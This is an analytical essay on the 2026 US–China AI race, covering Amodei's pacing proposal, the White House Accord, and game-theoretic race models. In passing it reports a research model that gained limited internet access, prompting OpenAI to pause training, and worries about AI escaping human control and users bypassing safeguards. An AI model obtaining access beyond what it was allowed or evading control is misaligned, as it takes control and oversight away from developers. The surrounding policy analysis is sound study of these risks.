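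Beijing objected to the terms of the proposal more than to the idea of caution. Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment while seeking its cooperation. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". A few days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of copying capabilities from American models, an accusation that China's commerce ministry dismissed as groundless.

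### A lead as time or as a margin

Amodei and Trump agreed on more than their exchange suggested. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. Amodei concluded from this that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If they lead by nine months, they can spend nine months on safety, but any further delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

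Under this rule, a country that believes in the AI windfall can still invest in safety, but the belief limits how much delay it can accept. The diffusion framing sets no such limit because it has no point at which the race is won.

After the summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the country's lead at a year or more, perhaps as much as two, and gave it as a reason not to slow down.

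If Trump believed those figures, he had reason to think the country could take much of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted without losing its lead. His refusal therefore supports Rendall and colleagues' doubt that his administration would use a lead to work on safety.

There is a stronger case for preserving a lead than the one Trump made. If AI speeds up AI research, a month's delay now could set a country back by much more than a month later on. Nobody can measure the lead precisely, either, so a government that overestimates it could slow down for longer than its lead allows. But faster research is also Amodei's main reason for alarm, and it leaves less time to notice that something is going wrong.

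Trump's low estimate of the danger could explain his refusal even if he doesn't believe in an exclusive prize. The earlier calculation about six months of testing included a version where the loser still gets 90. If there is no risk of catastrophe for the tests to reduce, as someone who considers the danger a hoax would assume, releasing the system at once is worth 96 in that version and testing it first is worth 94. The country therefore skips the tests even though the loser keeps nearly everything.

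The administration was also less absolute in practice. In June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. According to Garekar, the White House had to use export control law because the country had no AI safety law. The ban restricted the use of finished models but not the training of new ones, so it probably did little to reduce the lead. Still, it shows that officials would hold back an American company's products when the threat seemed specific and close.

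### How many months America could spend

Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets companies slow down by the length of that lead, unless something lengthens it at the same time. He proposed tighter controls on chips, remote access to data centers and theft of models. According to Kumari's (2026) summary of the essay in *AI slow down*, he thought these measures could widen the lead over three to five years. The dangerous swarm he described could arrive within one year, so the country might have to use up its lead before the controls had widened it much.

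ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is the most detailed attempt to work out how a slowdown would affect the American lead over China. It starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. The article adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models private for longer than Chinese companies do. By simple subtraction, a one-year American slowdown would leave the United States three months behind.

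But subtraction assumes that Chinese labs would keep advancing at the same speed, even though they learn a great deal from American labs. They train on the outputs of American models, buy specialized training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, and adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work. The article estimates that without any of this help Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind, in which case a one-year slowdown would leave the United States a month or two ahead.

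The true figure probably lies between those extremes. In a slowdown, Chinese labs would keep what they have already learned, and American models would still improve, but more slowly. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. However, the estimates of how much Chinese labs gain from copying rest on little evidence, and American companies have recently made copying harder. Chinese labs also seem closest to American labs in programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

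Holding finished models back for more testing would shrink the lead even less, because Chinese labs would also have to wait to learn from them. But it would not achieve what Amodei most wanted, because a company could keep a model from the public for six months while using it to build the next one.

Even a feasible slowdown might be too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei's limit therefore also applies to Lifland's fallback plan, and only an agreement with China would remove it.

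Neither Amodei nor Lifland can show how long alignment will take. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland's estimate of many years is also a judgment. If alignment takes 18 months, a lead of nine months plus good export controls might nearly be enough, but if it takes ten years, even the two-year lead that Trump mentioned would make little difference.

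### What a lead would be worth

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, questioned the premise that Amodei and Trump shared. He agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but he thought Amodei had asserted the value of a lead without demonstrating it. A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyberattacks, robotics, factories or adoption, and different countries can lead in each at the same time. In his view, the lead that matters is a specific gap that changes what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch a cyberattack that the victim cannot detect or recover from.

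Amodei did offer one mechanism, that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard replied that a better model doesn't mine minerals, build factories or move equipment to a battlefield. This is a good objection to treating model quality as the whole of national power, but it does not show that a Chinese lead would be harmless. If factories matter, an advanced model might be worth more to the country that can manufacture more drones. The objection is stronger against the idea that an American lead in models would be decisive by itself.

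Bauschard also thought Amodei contradicted himself by warning that AI might escape human control while assuming that the Chinese state could control it as a weapon. Amodei partly addresses this in the passage that Bauschard quotes, where he says that Chinese projects would risk creating misaligned AI, and that they could dominate democracies even if they avoided it. But he then contrasts them with American companies that are "carefully preventing" such risks, which is hard to reconcile with his own account of incidents across the American industry, including at Anthropic.

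An overwhelming lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A lead that gave the United States years for safety work might therefore provoke a war before that work could be done. If Bauschard is right that both sides exaggerate what a lead is worth, falling slightly behind would not be a disaster, and the United States could slow by more than Amodei's rule allows.

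### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Amodei, Musk and Huang for their own companies. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of controls, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
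- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force and sets no penalties. The government did not appoint a common auditor or specify how auditors should test, so a company could meet its commitments with a much weaker audit than its competitors'. The text does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

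The accord drops Amodei's limits on the rate of progress and does not otherwise restrict how fast companies may develop AI. It keeps a weaker form of his evaluators, calling for an independent auditor but not promising permanent access like an employee's. Companies agreed to commit staff, money and access to safety, and the government did not ask them to delay. One would expect these terms from people who think the country's position depends on speed, though they would also suit companies that dislike rules.

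Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei (2026) kept asking for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, which outlined a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then. Amodei still rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

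### OpenAI's pause

While the politicians argued, OpenAI had already paused some of its work. In August, before Amodei's essay, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then resumed frontier training without live internet access.

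These pauses support Sacks's claim that companies can slow down on their own. OpenAI did so during intense competition, without a law or any promise that its rivals would do the same. But both pauses were short, and the one in September followed a specific failure that the company had to fix. They are little evidence of whether a company would pause for six months to study a danger that had not yet appeared, which is closer to what Amodei had in mind.

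### Talks with China

During a visit to the White House on September 24, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Two days later their governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, to begin in November. Trump ruled out developing AI jointly, saying it would mean "giving away secrets", according to MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI*.

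The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. At the regional summit there on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

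Amodei had ranked possible agreements by difficulty. Bans on certain dangerous uses would be relatively easy, followed by tests for acute risks, a global standards body and perhaps a limit on how fast AI improves itself. A broad limit on AI development would be much harder, because a country that secretly broke it could gain an enormous advantage. The results of the talks were no harder to agree on than the easiest items on his list. An incident channel slows neither country's AI development, so even leaders who believe in a decisive prize can accept one.

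Xi's calls for caution are weak evidence that China would accept a slowdown. The country that is behind gains the most if the country ahead stops, and Trump read Chinese proposals that way, saying "they want to stop our progress". But Chinese leaders also have ordinary reasons to fear AI that nobody can control. Beijing's willingness to slow its own companies would be better evidence, and neither government offered to slow its own.

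### Elections, share sales and lawsuits

Many people in this dispute had other reasons for their positions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in its leaked prospectus it set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Some readers thought Amodei's essay was marketing. A limit on the pace of development would also benefit whichever companies were ahead when it began, and Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled ahead of everyone else.

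Altman's conduct was also mixed. He delayed OpenAI's share sale until at least 2027, citing safety, while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. If Sacks was right about lawsuits, OpenAI and Anthropic had a financial reason to be careful whatever they believed about China. The commitment to embedded evaluators is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than the essays, because outsiders with that much access could publicly embarrass the company.

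The midterm elections were less than two months away, and data centers had become unpopular in both parties. A Politico poll found that two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and that 44% of the Trump supporters surveyed would have preferred a pause. Refusing a pause was therefore not an obvious way for Trump to win votes, which makes it somewhat more likely that he meant what he said about winning. But he also expected AI to enrich the country. On the day the companies signed the accord, he argued that restrictions would stifle growth, an objection that would apply even if China had no AI industry.

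## The first race models, in which a more exclusive prize means less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016, models a race to build the first powerful AI. Amodei came close to one of its results 13 years later, when he argued that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as they led China. In the model, that limit holds only if the rival thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If the rival would still benefit after losing, the leader can slow down for safety by more than its lead.

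### How much safety a lead can buy

Each team in the model has a capability, meaning how quickly it could build AI without precautions. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety is also its chance of success, so a winner with a safety of 0.4 succeeds 40% of the time. If the winner fails, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

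Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out higher values, at which a team would prefer the disaster.

Enmity is the winner's advantage over the loser, on a scale where winning is worth 1. In the earlier calculation about six months of testing, a loser who kept 90 out of 100 had an enmity of 0.1, and one who kept 10 had an enmity of 0.9. Even without hatred, enmity can be high because the technology would give the winner so much power that losing is dangerous, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) explain in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Someone who comes to believe that the AI windfall is exclusive therefore has a higher enmity toward their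 rivals.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead in capability *L* and the enmity *e*. The rival can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *L*. It compares two options:

- If it overtakes, it wins with a safety just under *s* − *L*, which is also its expected payoff.
- If it stays behind, the leader wins, and the rival expects *s* × (1 − *e*).

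Overtaking pays when *s* − *L* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *L*/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety of *L*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose any more, the rival would cut its own safety and win. For a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
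| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

In the middle row, a leader that tried a safety of 0.6 would lose. The rival could win with a safety of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would expect from letting the leader win.

In every row, the leader's safety equals its lead plus the rival's safety. At an enmity of 1, the rival gives up all its precautions, so the leader can use only its lead for safety, as Amodei said. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can have twice that much safety. Nobody knows how to convert these units into months of testing, so we can't use the model to work out how long the United States could pause. But in the model, the answer depends on enmity as well as the size of the lead.

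The leader's level of safety also depends on what its rival believes. Armstrong and colleagues gave all teams the same enmity, but only the rival's enmity matters in the calculation above. A leader that expected everyone to share the gains would still have to cut its safety if its rival expected the winner to take everything. If American officials who describe AI as a winner-take-all contest persuade Beijing that it is one, they could therefore reduce how much safety America can maintain while competing. Rendall and colleagues feared that such talk could start a race. In the model, it also makes an existing race more dangerous.

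### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams' capabilities are assigned at random. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. With more teams, the top two tend to be closer in capability, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead.

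Extra teams can make the race safer, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. But frontier companies can compare their models with their competitors' in public, so their race is probably closer to the case where extra teams add danger. This supports the earlier objection that a long lead over China would not ease the pressure American companies put on each other.

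Less obviously, more information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows both. Teams that don't know any capabilities can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut them, and once all capabilities are public, even two strong teams will do so if they are close in capability.

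Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this result depends on how much luck affects the race. In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. They added "decisiveness", which measures how much a small advantage in performance improves a state's chance of winning. When decisiveness is very high and enmity is also high, public information is more dangerous than private information, as in the 2013 model. When luck matters more, public information is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up. States that know no one's capability, not even their own, are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

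People who see AI development as a sprint usually expect both an exclusive prize and a decisive contest, in which a small lead settles the result. Each belief reduces safety in the model. If luck decides nearly everything, a state gains little by cutting corners, and both sides choose full safety however much they want to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can make the race more dangerous.

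The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the effect of secrecy. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. The example shows that a state can race to catch up with a rival that is actually behind. It is weaker evidence about precautions, because the clearest result was a larger arsenal.

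### Races with near and distant prizes

Armstrong and colleagues considered only the final prize. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) added the income that developers earn along the way. In each round, developers share the market for the AI they have built so far, and whoever finishes the last round first also wins a much larger prize. Developers who skip safety precautions save the cost of them in every round and move faster, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out all their winnings, and they lose a round's income if others find out.

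The developers tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than work out the best strategy in advance, so the model shows which habits spread. Some developers are always careful, some are always careless, and others start out careful and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

In the main example, the final prize is worth 10,000 and the market is worth 4 per round. Averaged over a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and matters far more than the market. It hardly matters if the race lasts a million rounds, because it is then worth only 0.01 per round. Sprinters expect something like the short race, and marathoners expect something like the long one.

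Suppose careless developers in the short race are 1.5 times as fast. Two careless developers then earn more on average than two careful ones as long as their chance of a setback is below 33% (1 − 1/1.5). But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half, so carelessness spreads as long as the chance of a setback is below 78% (1 − 1/(3 × 1.5)). Between 33% and 78%, developers are careless even though they would all earn more on average if they were all careful.

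The long race has a similar middle range, but there the developers are too careful. Skipping safety precautions to go faster brings them little, opponents have time to respond in kind, and others have many chances to catch them. The limits of this range depend mainly on the chances of a setback and of getting caught.

| Chance of a setback | Near prize | Distant prize |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Developers are careless and earn more that way. Enforcing safety does harm. | Developers are careless and earn more that way. Enforcing safety does harm. |
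| Medium | Developers are careless but would earn more if all were careful. Enforcing safety helps. | Developers are careful but would earn more if all moved faster. Enforcing safety does harm. |
| High | Developers are careful anyway. Safety rules change little. | Developers are careful anyway. Safety rules are mostly unnecessary. |

With more than two developers in the short race, the medium range grows until the high range disappears, because one careless developer is enough to win. A government that expects a short race among several companies should therefore be more interested in safety rules than one that expects a long race. House Speaker Mike Johnson drew the opposite conclusion, but he was worried about China, which Congress cannot regulate, whereas the rule in the model binds every developer in the race.

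The model also defines harm narrowly, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average earnings. By that measure, a 30% chance of losing everything is acceptable if it makes development 1.5 times as fast. They report similar results when a setback hurts all the racers, but that still leaves out everyone else, few of whom would accept a 30% chance of losing control of AI so that developers could finish sooner. The model is therefore a better guide to how developers will behave than to when governments should leave them alone.

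The model sets the length of the race and its developers respond to that length correctly, whereas real developers have to guess how long the race will be. If they wrongly think the prize is near, they may behave as they would in a short race. Han and colleagues acknowledged that talk about how close AGI is could strongly affect the race, but left this effect for future work. In a follow-up on rewards and punishments, Han warned that belief in an AI race may lead people to cut corners whether or not the race is real.

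### The Windfall Clause

If an exclusive prize makes the race dangerous, companies could agree in advance to share it. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any extreme profits. They suggested that the largest obligations could begin when a company's annual profits reached 1% of the world's economic output, a level for which they found no historical example. In their sample scheme, the company would give away 20% of its profits between 1% and 10% of world output, and 50% of any profits above 10%.

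They were mainly concerned with unemployment and inequality. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, put the promise into Armstrong and colleagues' equations to see what it would do for safety. If the winner donates part of the prize to causes that the loser also values, the loser has less reason to fear losing. The promise therefore multiplies enmity by

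(1 − *t*) / (1 − *t* × *d*)

where *t* is the share of the prize that the winner donates and *d* is how much worse a company considers the donation than keeping the money. If *d* is 0, the company is equally happy either way, and if *d* is 1, it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. The leader's safety is then its lead divided by the new, lower enmity.

With the earlier lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, and with *d* at 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.4 if no one makes a promise. If the companies promise half the prize, enmity falls to about 0.31 and safety rises to 0.64. A promise of about 71% makes full safety possible. The leader also benefits, because a smaller share of a prize that survives can be worth more than all of one that probably won't. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 with no promise to 0.51 when it promises half and 0.71 when it promises 71%.

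Small promises increase safety much less. Under the sample scheme, a company with profits of 2% of world output would give away about 10% of those profits, raising the leader's safety only from 0.4 to 0.43. A scheme designed to relieve poverty could therefore raise a great deal of money and barely slow the race. The total share given away would approach half only if a company's profits were far above 10% of world output.

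Bova and colleagues found that companies have the most to gain from signing when the race is most dangerous. They suggest that the promise should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company gives up profits alone. They also found that companies would usually still prefer having the agreement after learning who was ahead. But that makes the promise credible only until the race ends, because the winner has by then already benefited from a safer race and would be richer if it kept the money.

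A court could force an ordinary company to pay, but O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company with such large profits might bribe judges or otherwise escape enforcement. States are even harder to bind, because no court could make the United States or China hand over part of a windfall. A government could also tax or nationalize a company that had signed. Taxes mostly benefit the taxing country's own citizens, so if the United States taxed an American winner heavily, China would lose as much as before.

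The equations also assume that the winner can divide the prize like money. This assumption fits rivals who fear losing sales better than rivals who fear military domination. If China's leaders think an American victory would leave their country defenseless, a share of the profits will not reassure them much. The Windfall Clause might therefore reduce enmity among American companies but do little to reduce it between the United States and China.

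States would need an agreement that each side has a continuing reason to keep. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model an agreement in which the country that is behind gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, this works only if the gap between the countries falls within certain limits. Joint AI development with China would involve similar sharing, and Trump has already ruled it out.

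### What changes when the assumptions change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by only half a unit, the same lead in their model would allow the leader twice as much safety. They recommend steering research toward kinds of AI where neglecting safety brings little advantage. Safety work that attracts customers, as in the diffusion framing, might not reduce speed at all.

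However, making safety easier to achieve can have a perverse effect, which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the contest but also to cause a disaster for both sides. A state that waits long enough can master the technology and deploy it safely, unless its rival ends the race first.

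In one example, enmity is 0.3. When deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states hold back from using it. When the risk is below about 17%, they deploy it at every stage of the race. Engineers who reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make each use safer but the whole race more dangerous. Reducing the risk further would make the race safer, because the states already deploy the technology at every stage and cannot become more reckless.

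The effect appears where danger was the only thing keeping the states from deploying the technology, so it doesn't mean that safety research is usually harmful. Bitter enemies are more likely to deploy the technology however dangerous it is, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the total risk. The effect would be a stronger objection to research that makes a forbidden weapon just safe enough to use than to research on AI that companies already sell.

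The 2013 model also has a single finish, and the team with the highest score always reaches it first, so a longer lead always allows at least as much safety as a shorter one. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a deployment can fail without ending the race, and a state that is behind can still win by luck. If enmity is high and the trailing state's weaker technology has a fair chance of working, that state may gamble on deploying now instead of waiting to catch up. The total risk is then higher than in an even race. A careful leader can't remove that risk by waiting, because every delay gives its rival another chance to gamble. The leader may even deploy early to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

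This weakens Anthropic's argument that a longer American lead would improve safety. Chip controls that left China unable to compete could reduce the risk, but controls that left it desperate and still able to compete could increase it. The model does not show which effect the current controls would have. Stafford and colleagues caution against using it to decide how large the gap between great powers should be, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. Reducing enmity has stronger support, because lower enmity never increases the risk in their model, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or in the version with luck.

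Losers may also cause a disaster, by running dangerous tests during the race or by continuing to develop AI after someone else has won. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster too, both sides spent less on safety. Each state's precautions still slowed it down just as much but protected it less, because part of the danger now came from its rival. This is probably closer to the real situation than a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since several AI companies are testing powerful systems at once.

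Finally, the teams in the 2013 model know exactly what the prize is worth to each other, while governments do not. Their most important mistake may be misjudging what the other side expects. If American leaders wrongly think that China expects the winner to take everything, they will choose as little safety as they would if it were true. Chinese leaders could say that they expect to share the gains, but they would have reason to say this even if they were racing, since a front-runner that relaxes is easier to overtake. Real leaders may also be more cautious or more reckless than the equations assume, which is one reason researchers have since run such races with human players.

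## Models of two states choosing whether to race or pause

Armstrong and colleagues assume that no team considers an AI disaster worse than total defeat. Anyone who thinks that losing control of AI could cause human extinction would probably consider disaster worse, and a state that does so may have a selfish reason to hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modeled such states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to test a common objection to a moratorium on superintelligence, which is that each country would gain by continuing whatever the other did.

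### When a catastrophe is worse than losing

Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, plays the same role as enmity in the 2013 model and runs from 0 to 1 (winner-take-all).
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be for both states. Winning safely is worth 1, losing everything is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth minus *C*.
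- Technological uncertainty is, in the authors' description, doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas somebody always builds it, so the variable really measures how much luck decides the winner.

Each state either pauses, which means taking full precautions, or races. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe. The authors chose that figure after looking at surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such a disaster. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely, so a pause in this model is not a lasting ban.

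Take two equally capable states and a low uncertainty of 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of them races instead, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, and the chance of a catastrophe rises from zero to about 12%. The formulas in the paper's appendix then reduce to a simple test. Against a rival that pauses, racing pays if

0.318 × *W* > 0.123 × (1 + *C*)

The left side is the extra chance of winning, multiplied by how much better winning is than losing. The right side is the chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by its cost, which includes the lost victory as well as *C*. When *W* is 1, a state does better by pausing if *C* is above about 1.59. When *W* is 0.7, another case the authors plot, the threshold is only about 0.81.

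Racing adds 32 percentage points to the chance of winning, and is equally dangerous, whether the winner takes everything or the loser keeps 30% of the prize. But a leader gains less by winning when the loser keeps a share, so a milder catastrophe is enough to make racing a bad choice. A leader with a *C* of 1, who thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, should race if the winner takes everything and pause if the loser keeps 30%.

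A state must fear catastrophe much more to pause when its rival is already racing. *C* must then exceed about 8.9 when *W* is 1, or 5.9 when *W* is 0.7. The rival will probably win, so pausing alone lowers the chance of a catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%.

The model has four possible outcomes. With *W* at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, the formulas place them at these values of *C*:

| Outcome and the paper's name for it | Equal states | One state leads by 0.2 |
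|---|---|---|
| Both race ("Preemption") | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other ("Trust") | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races ("Subversion") | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Dropping precautions gains a state 0.15 on the scale that measures the lead, so a laggard that is 0.2 behind can't quite catch up by racing. It can still win with some luck, and racing against a leader that pauses raises its chance from 12% to 38%, so it keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6. The leader will probably win anyway, so it can pause at a much lower *C*. Stafford and colleagues also found, in a model with quite different rules, that a desperate laggard can be dangerous.

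Luck makes pausing more attractive, as it did in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold from 1.59 to about 0.76, because a state is then less likely to win by cutting corners.

### Why fear might make no difference

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, models a state's choice between deploying AGI first and letting its rival do so. In this model, fear of a catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. Suppose the AGI has an 85% chance of being safe, whoever deploys it. Deployment costs 1, the first state to deploy gets the whole prize, worth 3, and each state would lose 20 in a catastrophe.

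- Deploying first is worth 0.85 × 3 − 0.15 × 20 − 1, or −1.45.
- Letting the rival deploy is worth −0.15 × 20, or −3.

The state deploys, although it expects to be worse off than if AGI had never existed. If the loss from a catastrophe were 200 instead, deploying would be worth −28.45 and letting the rival deploy would be worth −30. Deploying is better by 1.55 in both cases, because both options include the same expected loss from catastrophe, which cancels out. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for situations in which competition makes a state deploy at an expected loss. A worse catastrophe enlarges the region, because it makes more deployments carry an expected loss but doesn't prevent any of them.

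The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when a state holds back. Tan assumes that the rival then deploys an equally dangerous system, so holding back prevents nothing. Roussel and colleagues allow for the rival to pause too, in which case holding back can prevent the catastrophe. If the rival in Tan's example also waited, both states would get 0, which is better than −1.45, so a state that was sure its rival would wait should wait too. Tan similarly accepts that a leader could put safety first if reliable monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy AGI for a long time.

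Tan's assumption describes a race already underway. It fits the American companies fairly well, since several are competing at the frontier and none can count on the others to wait. Whether it fits the United States and China is less clear. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they take the sale of H200 chips as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced.

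Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race in Tan's model if each side thinks it is the safer one. Suppose a state gives its own AGI an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. The benefit of going first rises from 2.55 to 11.55 when the harm from a catastrophe rises from 20 to 200. Someone who greatly fears a catastrophe and shares Anthropic's view that Chinese labs are less careful therefore has a strong reason to hurry.

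Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of a global disaster, would not slow the race by itself. The Hugging Face break-in was a small test of this prediction, and the governments' inaction afterward is roughly what Tan would expect. However, the break-in may not have raised Trump's low estimate of the danger, so we can learn little from his refusal about how a frightened leader would behave.

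In these models, belief in an exclusive prize is dangerous whether or not fear of a catastrophe restrains states. In Tan's model, a state has no reason to go first if the follower receives half of the gains. In the example above, a follower's share of about 43% would be enough to stop states from deploying AGI whose expected harm to both exceeded its benefits. The required share rises to 49% if a catastrophe would cause a loss of 200.

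### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to a race. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. People who think an AI race is inevitable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how a prisoner's dilemma can become a trust dilemma. Suppose the first country to build AGI gets 100 and the other gets 10. A country that speeds up while its rival stays careful raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 20% of the 90-point difference, or 18. If speeding up also raises each country's expected loss from catastrophe by 10, the country that speeds up still comes out ahead,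 and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loser would get 90 instead of 10, speeding up gains only 2, which is less than the expected loss of 10, and the countries are in a trust dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues assume that one careless country is enough to expose both to the whole cost. Once one country has sped up, the other faces that cost whatever it does, so the cost cancels out of its decision, as in Tan's model, and it should speed up too. Fear of the cost can therefore keep both countries careful if each expects the other to be, but it gives neither a reason to be careful alone.

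Some models are prisoner's dilemmas because they leave out the risk of catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By that measure, a country that slows down for safety always becomes less secure.

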